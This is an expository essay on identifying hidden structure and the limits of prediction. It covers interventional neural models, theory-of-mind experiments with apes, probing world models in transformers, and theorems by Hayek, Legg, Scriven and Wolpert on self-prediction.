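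Interventions can distinguish theories that fit the same recordings. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, compare three theories of how a brain makes a decision. In one, activity returns to a single resting point unless an input drives it away. In another, it adds up evidence and keeps the total. In the third, it settles into one of two stable states. All three can produce activity that looks the same to someone who only observes it.

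Hidden variables can often be mixed without changing a model's predictions. For example, a model might replace two variables with their sum and difference. An experiment can rule out such mixtures by setting one variable to a chosen value, regardless of its past, while leaving the other alone. Tolle and colleagues proved that if, for every pair of hidden variables, some intervention separates the two in this way, then the variables and their dynamics are identifiable apart from order, scale and zero point. The proof also makes assumptions about the noise and how the hidden variables affect the recordings.

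Interventions aren't enough if the model can't represent the true dynamics. Tolle and colleagues simulated all three decision systems and trained linear and nonlinear models on data that included interventions. In the best of ten training runs, the nonlinear model recovered all three systems, but the linear model merged the two valleys into one. Tolle and colleagues also used recordings from macaques and people whose brains were electrically stimulated. With these recordings, they could check only how well the model predicted responses to stimulation it hadn't seen, which is a harder test than predicting ordinary activity but still a test of outputs. Interventions are also far from routine in the field. A recent survey, *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026), calls identifiability a central challenge and describes current methods as fundamentally observational.

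### Do apes represent what others believe?

The same problem has divided researchers who study apes. People often predict what others will do by considering what they see, want and believe. Apes also predict one another's actions, but it is unclear whether they represent mental states to do this.

*Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?* describes an experiment by Brian Hare and colleagues. A subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee entered a room from different sides. Both could see one piece of food, but a screen hid another piece from the dominant. Subordinates tended to go for the hidden piece, as if they knew what the dominant could see.

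Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued that experiments like this can't show that chimpanzees represent seeing. A chimpanzee can observe only that a rival is facing the food with nothing in the way. A mind-reading chimpanzee would infer from this that the rival sees the food and will therefore try to take it. Another chimpanzee might make the same prediction without inferring that the rival sees anything, by following a rule that rivals try to take food they have faced. They argued that since mind-reading always has to start from something observable, there will always be a rule about behaviour that gives the same prediction.

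Tests of false belief make the simplest rules less plausible. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the standard version for children. A doll, Sally, puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. A child who understands that Sally still believes the marble is in the basket will say that she will look there.

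Apes can't answer such questions, so Krupenye and colleagues (2016) tracked their eyes, a method others had developed for infants. They showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans films in which a person in an ape costume hid in one of two haystacks while an actor watched. The actor went away, and the figure left the scene. When the actor returned to search, most of the apes that looked at either haystack looked first at the one where he had last seen the figure. The figure had gone, so they weren't looking at its real location. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, notes that many researchers had thought other animals couldn't attribute false beliefs.

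Apes have also passed a test that required them to act. Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) found in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* that apes, as a group, responded differently to a person who needed help depending on whether that person's belief was true or false. But Povinelli and Vonk's objection applies to both experiments. The apes might have learned that people search for an object in the last place they faced it, without representing what those people believe.

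### The barrier test

Povinelli and Vonk had suggested a way to make such rules less plausible, building on an idea from the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. An animal would first learn from its own experience whether it could see through an unfamiliar object, and then have to predict the behaviour of someone else whose view the same object might block.

Kano and colleagues (2019) tested apes with barriers that looked alike from a distance. Up close, some apes found that they could see through the barrier, while others found that they couldn't. All of them then watched an actor go behind a similar-looking barrier while someone moved an object he was looking for. Only the apes that had experienced the barrier as opaque showed that they expected him to search in the object's old location.

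This is better evidence than the haystack test because both groups saw the same film, so no cue in the actor's behaviour could explain the difference between the groups. The apes also had no earlier chance to learn how people behave behind this barrier. They must have used their own experience to predict what the actor would do.

But the experiment doesn't show that the apes represented a belief. An ape might represent only that the actor hadn't seen the object move, and expect anyone who missed a change to act as before. Or it might have learned that events behind the barrier didn't affect its own actions, and applied the same rule to the actor. Both explanations are more abstract than a rule about which way someone is facing, and in the first, the ape already represents something about what another individual has seen. There is therefore stronger evidence that apes represent what others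 have seen than that they represent beliefs. Anticipatory looking is also a delicate measure, and several attempts to replicate the results of the infant versions of the test have failed.

Dogs don't seem to pass a test based on the same idea. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports that dogs don't use their experience of a barrier to infer what others can see. This contrast suggests that not every social animal uses its own experience in this way. The result doesn't prove that dogs can't represent seeing, because they might have failed to connect their experience of the barrier with the test.

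The dispute has since extended to communication. Townrow and Krupenye reported that bonobos pointed to hidden food more often when a human partner didn't know where it was. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, objects that the situation wasn't new to the bonobos. In earlier trials, they had learned that a partner who had watched someone hide the food would hand it over even if they didn't point. They could therefore have learned when pointing was unnecessary without thinking about what the partner knew.

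Another recent study, *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents*, is about the ability to keep track of individuals who are out of sight, which many of these tests require. It notes that apes can reliably follow one hidden object but struggle with more than one. An ape might therefore fail a complicated test of belief because it lost track of what was hidden where.

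Combining the pointing task with unfamiliar barriers could answer Tauzin's objection. A bonobo would first learn whether it could see through a barrier, then meet a partner who stood behind a similar one while someone hid the food. If the bonobo pointed more when the first barrier had been opaque than when it had been see-through, past rewards from partners who had plainly watched the hiding would not explain the difference. But the bonobo might still represent only what its partner had seen, not what the partner believed.

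## What trained neural networks learn about the source of their data

Neural networks are useful for testing whether learning to predict data produces a model of the process that generates it. Researchers can write the program that produces a network's training data, so they know the hidden state behind every observation. They can also record and change the network's *activations*, the numbers its units compute as it processes an input. With an ape, researchers can't control everything it learns from or read its expectations directly.

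### Reading a game board from lists of moves

Othello players take turns placing tiles on a board of 64 squares. Each new tile turns over any of the opponent's tiles trapped in a line between it and another of the player's tiles, and a move is legal only if it turns over at least one. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves. They gave the network only the names of the squares, not a board or the rules, but it learned to choose legal moves reliably.

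Li, Hopkins and colleagues used *probing* to find out whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a small separate program that takes the network's activations at some point in a game and predicts what is on each square. Researchers fit the probe on games where they know the board, then test it on other games. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Li, Hopkins and colleagues could decode the board reliably only with more complicated probes.

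*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why linear probes had trouble reading the colours of tiles from Othello-GPT. The network records tiles as "mine" or "yours" from the current player's point of view, not as black or white. A black tile is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe with fixed weights can't convert this record into colours. A linear probe trained to identify "mine", "yours" or "empty" worked well. A probe can therefore fail because researchers chose the wrong description of the world, even if the network has the right information.

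Decoding the board from the network's activations doesn't show that the network uses that information. Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested this by altering the activations to match a different board, and the network's next moves changed to suit it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this as confirmation that the board record plays a causal role. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect just by adding a fixed pattern to the activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares decoding the board to discovering that whoever has been calling out legal moves has also arranged two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches the game. Altering the activations is like moving a seed and listening for a different call.

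Researchers have found this result in more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without using labelled examples. The features were also very similar across models.

### Beliefs about hidden states

The moves in Othello completely determine the board. But when the data leave the hidden state uncertain, an ideal predictor can track only a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the observations so far. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, tested whether transformers track belief states.

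One of the sources has three hidden states, each with its own letter, A, B or C. In one version, the source stays in the same state with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise moves to one of the other two. It then prints the letter of its current state with probability 0.85, or one of the other letters with probability 0.075 each. An observer who starts with no information and sees an A should assign states A, B and C probabilities of 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If another A follows, the probability of state A rises to 0.97. If a B follows, the three probabilities become 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05.

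Each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained transformers on the letters alone, then looked for a linear map from the activations to the ideal beliefs. The points produced by this map formed nearly the same fractal.

Tracking the beliefs helps a network predict this source well, because any change in them also changes the probabilities of the next letter. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers on this source for 10 million steps, and both the prediction error and the error in the decoded beliefs fell fairly steadily. In a run of 100 million steps, the error in the beliefs eventually rose a little and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer can't calculate the ideal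 beliefs exactly and may learn an approximation.

Natural language has no known list of hidden states, so Jerpelea (2026) added known hidden states to generated text in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. Jerpelea used a language model to write 400,000 short documents while nudging its activations in one of eight unrelated directions at a time. The directions were arranged in a ring. From one token (a word or piece of a word) to the next, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours.

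Jerpelea then trained a new transformer on the text alone. A linear probe of this transformer picked the active direction 58% of the time, compared with about 12.5% for guessing and 76% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the writer worked. A control network, trained on text in which the active direction could jump to any of the other seven, scored 52% on the same documents, so most of the first network's success didn't depend on learning the ring. The average activations for each direction were better evidence that it had learned the ring. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight items in a ring, the true order fitted these averages best, while for the control network it ranked near the middle.

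There is much less evidence from large language models trained on ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search for groups of features that form triangles or similar shapes with more corners. These shapes can be misleading because features that each respond to a different range of one variable can also produce them. Only one group passed tests of both prediction and intervention.

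### An incoherent map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) reached a much less favourable conclusion about transformers trained on taxi routes. Each training example listed an origin, a destination and the turns between them, and the network had to predict the next turn. The most accurate network was trained on random walks through Manhattan, and 99% of its turns were legal.

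The researchers then reconstructed a street map from the network's routes, using real streets wherever possible and adding a false one only when a route required it. The map was still a tangle, with some streets running in physically impossible directions. Occasional errors don't explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct routes produced a map much closer to the real one. The network also did much worse when the researchers repeatedly forced it to take detours. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the street map.

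Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the same network. They averaged its activations at each intersection to get a pattern for that place. On new rides, these patterns identified 99.6% of the intersections at least 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced the pattern for the taxi's real position with the pattern for another intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network chose the turn that would reach the destination from the false position. It never did this without the change, and did it only 8% of the time when they used random intersections.

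The network had also learned most of the streets. When the researchers inserted the pattern for an intersection and then entered a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew the most in 77% of cases. A separate part of the activations tracked the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

The network's routes looked incoherent because it stores 4,516 intersections in overlapping patterns. The patterns overlap because most of their variation lies in only 244 of the 1,600 available dimensions. If the signal for the current position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The network may then make a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the taxi's actual position, and the reconstruction then includes a false street.

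The tests made this more likely. Training rides usually began 9 moves from their destination, compared with 32 in the test used to reconstruct the map. The position signal was especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves but was still at least 20 moves from its goal. These cases made up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the test.

Beckmann and colleagues checked their explanation by strengthening the correct position signal after each move. The share of rides with no illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, which eliminated about two-thirds of the rides with illegal turns. The success rate on detours rose only from 63% to 72%, leaving about three-quarters of those failures. Weak position signals therefore explain the false streets better than they explain the trouble with detours. This network shows that bad behaviour doesn't determine what is inside a machine, which Moore's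 theorem already implies for good behaviour.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the law behind them. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions, even for solar systems it hadn't seen.

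The researchers then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. They gave the network 1% of the true forces for our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. In five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all of them nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and didn't depend on distance. When the search used answers from a comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law every time.

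The comparison program had an important advantage. A light planet's path around its sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, but the force on it does, so positions alone give little information about how forces compare between planets of different mass. This can't be the whole explanation, because the force on a single planet still varies with distance, and the network's predictions for our own solar system were also poor.

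In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure to how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting code. The network had to learn from data which bins were next to each other, and did so only roughly. Without accurate distances, it couldn't have calculated an inverse-square force.

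Liu and colleagues trained transformers on simpler orbits around a single sun and gave them the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the past positions during training to make small errors less likely to build up over many predicted steps. The networks predicted well, but what probes could recover from them depended on how many past positions the networks were given. With 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but the forces less well (about 0.9). When the networks were given only the latest two positions, probes recovered the forces almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

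Newton's laws suggest why. If **r**ₜ is the planet's position at step t and Δt is a short time between steps, then

**r**ₜ₊₁ ≈ 2**r**ₜ − **r**ₜ₋₁ + **a**(Δt)².

Without gravity, the planet would repeat its last movement, which gives the first two terms. The last term corrects for its acceleration **a**, which is proportional to the force. A network that sees two positions can predict well by calculating this correction, but one that sees 100 can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler could have done before Newton was born.

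The networks that saw more of the past also made more accurate long-range predictions, because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise. Rewarding predictive accuracy in this experiment would therefore have favoured the networks with less accurate information about the forces. Liu and colleagues probed the networks for forces instead of retraining them to predict forces, so their result doesn't show that the two-position networks would have passed the original test. They speculate that a network that had learned the force law would perform better in situations unlike its training data.

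### Why the results differ

Training rewards only the distinctions that improve the required predictions. Beckmann and colleagues showed this by comparing two networks of the same size trained on different taxi routes. The network trained on random walks learned an accurate map. The other was trained on the shortest routes with some noise added, and it seems not to have learned such a map. Its activations reliably identified only 17% of intersections, and it succeeded on 0.2% of detours. It had, however, learned to track the direction of the destination. Training on short routes probably rewards tracking the destination's direction but leaves out many of the turns a driver could make, while random walks include them.

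Researchers can also reward a network directly for representing the missing distinctions. Beckmann and colleagues tested a network trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. A probe could identify the next intersection from the network's activations for 95% of turns, compared with 82% for a similar network trained only to predict the next turn.

A network predicting legal moves in Othello doesn't always need to distinguish between boards, because different boards can allow the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues took a network that had learned Othello and retrained it to reconstruct the full board. When it got the board wrong, its version often still allowed exactly the right moves. The taxi network also represented intersections with the same legal turns similarly, which protected it from some mistakes because a turn chosen for the wrong intersection was often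 legal at the right one. But it could still tell those intersections apart, so a network can group states by what can happen next and still have a detailed map.

The amount of data also affects what a network learns. In a simplified experiment with waves, Liu and colleagues found that learning the order of position bins equally well took about 2.2 times as much data when the number of bins doubled. Beckmann and colleagues found that, during training, one taxi network learned legal turns and the direction of the destination before it could reliably tell intersections apart. A network can predict many turns correctly before it has an accurate map. But more data of the same kind might not help if the predictions don't depend on the missing structure.

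Finally, tests differ in whether they change the conditions or the task the network was trained on. Li, Hopkins and colleagues altered Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board but still had it predict legal moves. Vafa and colleagues gave their networks new tasks. In one, they assigned each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a transformer on a few examples. They then checked whether it gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one without that training scored 0.71. The Othello-trained transformer was also worse at giving different boards different labels, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.84.

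These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because a network can use a record of the board to choose moves without relying on that record when it learns something else. Engineers who want a network for one familiar task may need only the first ability, but understanding also requires the ability to answer questions about what would happen if conditions changed.

### Prediction loss as a measure of ability

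In late 2026, people arguing about AI safety began to debate what good prediction shows. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed comparing language models by perplexity, which is log loss on another scale. He argued that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and that developers should agree not to pass certain limits, based partly on perplexity, until they can monitor their models better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied that loss is an excellent research tool but misses what models gain from reinforcement learning after learning to predict text. For example, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general ability. Kaplan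 also objected that developers could easily game the measure, and that limiting perplexity would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that among openly released reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability has risen about half as fast as it has among the best openly released models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity alone would at most halve the speed of progress.

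## Limits on predicting systems as complex as the predictor

The networks that learned Othello and taxi routes were far larger than the rules and the street map behind their data. A brain that studies brains has no such size advantage, and Hayek (1952) argued in *The Sensory Order* that this puts an absolute limit on what people can explain about their own minds.

### Why Hayek thought no brain could explain itself

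Hayek thought that explaining something means building a model of it in the brain, which he considered a form of classification. He measured an object's complexity by the number of headings it falls under, and a classifier's complexity by the number of classes it can tell apart. Suppose a machine sorts apples by ten yes-or-no properties, such as whether they are ripe or bruised. Each apple has a complexity of 10. The machine has to tell apart every combination of properties, so its complexity is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

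Hayek concluded that a classifier must be more complex than the things it classifies. A brain could therefore explain only things simpler than itself, which excludes brains of its own kind. A more complex brain might explain ours, but it couldn't fully explain its own workings.

A similar, well-known adage is that if our brains were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand them. O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced it to a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, who credited his father, Emerson Pugh, and dated the remark to around 1938. Two sources that appear to be from 1980 credit the biologist Lyall Watson instead. A more complex brain is harder to understand but may also be better at understanding. The adage rests on the unsupported assumption that the difficulty always exceeds the ability. Hayek's argument would support that assumption if it worked.

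But Hayek measured the apple and the machine in different units. Ten yes-or-no properties amount to 10 bits, and so does a choice among 1,024 responses. A machine with ten sensors, each connected to its own lamp, would respond differently to every combination of properties. When both are measured in the same units, the classifier only has to match the variety of the things it classifies, much as the law of requisite variety requires of a controller.

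A weaker version of the argument holds. Suppose a machine has ten switches, and four of them record the whole machine's state. The machine has 1,024 possible states but the record has only 16, so many states must share the same record. For the same reason, no finite system can keep a complete record of its present state in one part of itself while the rest is free to vary.

### Representing every distinction at once

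The limit on records limits explanation only if explaining a system means representing every distinction in it at once. Hayek's argument depends on this premise, and one of his own examples shows why it is doubtful. He imagined a calculating machine that can't show any number above 999,999,999. 500,000,000 pairs of different numbers add up to that total, and many more pairs add up to smaller totals, so the machine can't show how many different calculations it can perform.

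Yet a person can easily work out how many pairs of different whole numbers the machine can add. The answer is 500,000,000 squared, or 25 followed by 16 zeros. That number is too long for the machine to show, but someone could use the same machine to multiply 5 by 5, then write the zeros on paper. Nobody has to represent each addition, because the additions follow a pattern.

Hayek also argued that a complete account of how the mind pictures the world would have to include a picture of that picture, then a picture of that one, and so on forever. Programs can avoid this regress. *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (2017) describes programs that print their own complete text. The following instruction does the same thing in English:

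Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys the instruction writes out all of it, including the part in quotation marks. The same words serve as both the order and the text to copy, so the instruction doesn't need to contain an endless series of copies. A program can contain a complete description of its own rules in the same way. But its rules are different from its present state, so the limit on the ten switches still applies.

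Hayek's conclusion was also milder than the adage. He distinguished explaining the principle behind something from explaining it in detail. People know how waves form and travel, for example, but will probably never predict the shape of a particular wave in the ocean. He thought people could explain the principle behind the brain, and might even use this knowledge to build a machine that reproduced the brain's action and predicted what it would do. His limit on what a brain can explain unaided therefore does not extend to what people can predict with the help of machines.

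### Simple programs that predict complex sequences

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) studied a more precise version of the question, about programs instead of brains. He considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a program can generate without using chance. A predictor is a program that reads the digits so far and guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence or predictor. Legg gave predictors unlimited time, memory and data, so a shortage of these can't explain any failure.

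A very simple predictor can learn sequences of any complexity. One example is a sequence of a million random binary digits followed by zeros forever. Any program that generates this sequence needs about a million bits, because it has to contain the random digits in some form. But a predictor that always guesses 0 gets about half a million digits wrong and then never makes another mistake.

In this example, the predictor succeeds only after the complex part of the sequence is over. Legg points out that a single short program can also learn any repeating sequence, however long and random the repeated string is. The program could find the shortest string whose repetition fits all the digits so far, then assume that the repetition will continue. If the string has a million random digits, the sequence never becomes simple, but the program still learns it. The program can be short because it gets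 the string from the data. It needs enough memory to store the million digits, so it is simpler than the sequence in program length but not in memory.

### A sequence built from wrong guesses

Legg also proved that every predictor fails completely on some sequence. To build it, run the predictor at each step and write down the opposite of its guess. Suppose a predictor always guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when they are tied. The first six steps are:

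| Step | Digits so far | Guess | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 0 1 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 0 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence alternates forever, and the predictor is always wrong. A simple program could predict this sequence correctly, but that program, like any other, would always be wrong on some other sequence.

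The defeating sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because a program that generates it needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse each guess. Randomizing its guesses doesn't help the predictor much. The program can estimate how likely the predictor is to guess each digit and write the less likely one, so the predictor does no better than tossing a coin.

So a predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least about n bits. It can't learn the sequence that defeats it, so that sequence must have a complexity of more than n bits. But the sequence is at most a fixed number of bits more complex than the predictor, so the predictor's complexity can't be below n by more than that fixed number.

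Legg showed that a complexity of about n is also enough. The predictor runs every program of up to n bits in parallel, finds one whose output matches the digits so far, and predicts that program's next digit. Some programs eventually stop producing digits, and no general method can identify all of them in advance, so the predictor needs another way to determine how long to wait. Legg therefore builds in the number of programs that never stop. The predictor waits until that many have produced the next digit, then makes its prediction. Early on, the programs it counts may include some that stop later, but eventually they include only those that never stop. For n = 1,000, storing this number takes about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the predictor has a fixed length.

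This is the most exact form of Hayek's limit, and it is weaker than his. The predictor must be about as complex as the most complex sequences it has to learn, but it need not be more complex. This requirement applies only if the predictor has to learn every sequence up to that complexity. A much simpler predictor may be enough for any particular sequence.

However, for every n, Legg constructed an exception, a sequence with a complexity of about n that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. He imagined a master predictor that always copies whichever short predictor has made the fewest mistakes so far, and chose the sequence in which every term differs from the master's prediction. At every step, a short predictor with the fewest mistakes makes another, so all of them go on making mistakes forever.

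### How slow the hardest sequences are

Sequences like this take a very long time to compute. Legg proved that a single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program computes the nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all sufficiently large n. After seeing n digits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and uses the first one that matches those digits.

Any real machine that keeps printing digits at a steady rate should meet this condition. Suppose a machine performs 10¹⁸ steps and prints one digit every second. By its hundredth digit it has performed 10²⁰ steps, far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰). So if the machine follows fixed rules without outside input, the short predictor will eventually learn to predict its output, however long the machine's program is.

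But "eventually" could be a very long time. After 100 digits, trying every program could take more than 10⁶⁰ steps, and a complex sequence might require far more than 100 digits. People trying to predict real machines are more likely to run out of time or data, since the short predictor shows that program length isn't what stops them.

Legg's limit applies again when predictors have limited time. If a predictor has one second to make each guess, a machine can make every guess wrong by running a copy of the predictor and outputting the opposite. This takes only slightly more than a second, because reversing a guess takes hardly any time.

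Legg also proved a limit on what anyone can prove about powerful predictors. Consider the claim that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. For any consistent set of mathematical axioms that can express such claims, nobody can use the axioms to prove one once n is large enough. Otherwise, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one and print the predictor it was about. The predictor would then have a short description, which his earlier theorem rules out. He estimated that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language.

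Ray Solomonoff devised a method that learns to predict every computable sequence, but no program can carry it out. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) extends an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that the method isn't truly universal. Every learning method needs assumptions that help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others.

### A person who defies every prediction

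In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965) imagined a human counterpart to Legg's defeating sequence, a person whose main aim is to falsify any prediction of what they will choose. Suppose Ada is such a person, and Ben tries to predict whether she will go through the left door or the right one. Ada knows everything Ben knows about her and has time to work out whatever he could infer from it. If the information implied that she would go left, she would work this out and go right, and vice versa. So if all the information is true, it can't imply either choice.

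Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help Ben, because Ada can work it out. Learning more about her doesn't help him either if she learns the same facts. Scriven compared this to Gödel's theorem, which shows that strengthening certain systems of axioms always leaves some statements unprovable. New knowledge would make some of Ada's choices predictable, but Ben could never predict all of them.

One objection is that if Ben knew everything about Ada, she would have to do what he predicted. Scriven proposed an experiment to show that people can defy predictions. Each time a predictor announces whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, he does the opposite. Even if the predictor is only guessing, each guess has a one-in-two chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have announced. After ten trials, the chance that Scriven has defied at least one matching announcement is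 1,023 in 1,024.

This shows that a person can defy a prediction they have heard, but Ada has to work out Ben's prediction first. Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, pointed out that Scriven had tacitly assumed Ada and Ben could both finish their calculations. But Ben has to take account of Ada's calculations, and Ada has to reproduce Ben's. Suppose each needs 10% more computing time than the other uses. If Ada uses 100 minutes, Ben needs 110, but then Ada needs 121. However much time they have, they can't both finish. If only Ben finishes, he predicts her correctly. If only Ada finishes, he has to guess, though he might still be right.

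For every person like Ada, there could therefore be a predictor with enough computing time to predict her, and for every predictor, a person with enough time to escape. Scriven needed the stronger claim that some person could escape every possible predictor. Giving Ada unlimited time doesn't rescue his argument, because Ben could have unlimited time too. If they can't both finish, neither would ever stop calculating, and Lewis and Richardson denied that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

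### A box with two lights

The race between Ben and Ada no longer matters if the predictor has to reveal its prediction. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. The box flashes green when someone enters the prediction "red" and red when someone enters "green", so a predictor that has to enter its prediction will be wrong no matter how much knowledge or computing power it has.

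The box contains little more than a switch, so it is far simpler than any predictor Laplace might have imagined. Its unpredictability comes from the connection between the forecast and the light, not from complexity. An encyclopedia article, *Self prediction*, suggests breaking that connection by having the predictor work from a dungeon or a distant planet. Dorst similarly argues in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that a predictor outside the universe could know what someone will enter into the box, and therefore which light will flash.

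No forecast entered into the box can be correct, but the person entering it can still easily understand the box completely. An electrician with a wiring diagram could say how the box would respond to either forecast, explain why, and work out what would happen if someone swapped the wires.

Philosophers disagree about why a predictor with perfect knowledge can't defeat the box. Ismael argues that nothing inside the universe could have such knowledge. To be certain of the future, a predictor would have to know that it had left out nothing that could interfere, and no number of facts about the present would guarantee that. Dorst thinks this doesn't solve the puzzle, and prefers Ismael's earlier view that laws of nature are patterns in everything that ever happens, including what the box does later. Neither view gives the predictor a way to enter a correct forecast.

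### Two predictors that ask about each other

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved limits on prediction that don't depend on anyone's motives. He treats observing, predicting and remembering as versions of the same task. An *inference device* is any physical system that can take up a question about the world and answer yes or no. It can infer a quantity if, for each possible value, someone can set it up so that it is guaranteed to answer correctly whether the quantity has that value.

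Every inference device fails at some question about itself. One such question is "Will your answer to this question be no?" If the device answers yes, it is wrong because it didn't answer no, and if it answers no, it is wrong because it did. Adding a second device to answer such questions doesn't solve the problem, because the two together form a larger device that faces the same kind of question.

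Wolpert's later paper, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), also considers two devices, Alice and Bob. He calls them distinguishable if the question put to one never restricts which questions can be put to the other. He proves that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other's answers. If Bob is asked, "Is Alice's answer yes?" and Alice is asked, "Is Bob's answer no?", their answers cannot both be correct.

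Bob is right only if he gives the same answer as Alice, and Alice is right only if she gives the opposite answer to Bob, so they can't both be right. If they could infer each other, someone could set up either of them to answer their own question correctly. Because they are distinguishable, someone could do this for both at once, and then both would be right, which is a contradiction.

One device may still be able to infer the other. But in a group whose members are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer the answers of all the rest. The proof doesn't depend on size, speed or the laws of physics, so it applies even to computers with unlimited power in a small universe without chance. Wolpert thinks this makes Laplace wrong in a limited sense, because no intelligence inside the universe could be guaranteed to answer every question about the universe's future.

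The theorem rules out only a guarantee that two predictors can correctly predict each other's answers for every pair of questions. They can still do so most of the time. Two friends can also each predict what the other will order for lunch, because their lunch orders aren't answers to questions about each other's predictions. Making both Alice and Bob more powerful does not remove this limit, though Hayek might have expected a larger device to escape it.

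### Predicting one's own choices

When people predict themselves, the predictor and the target are the same system. They may have no better way to learn what they will decide than to make the decision. *A Turing test for free will* (2013) argues that any general method for predicting decisions must take at least as many logical steps as the decisions themselves. Otherwise, a decision process could use the faster method to predict its own result, then choose the opposite.

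An outside predictor may be able to perform the same steps faster. If a chess player needs 20 minutes to choose a move, a computer with a perfect copy of the player's reasoning might finish in one minute. The player has to work through the steps at the speed of their own brain, so they have no general way to know the result early. The paper suggests that this is why people feel free even if physical laws determine their decisions.

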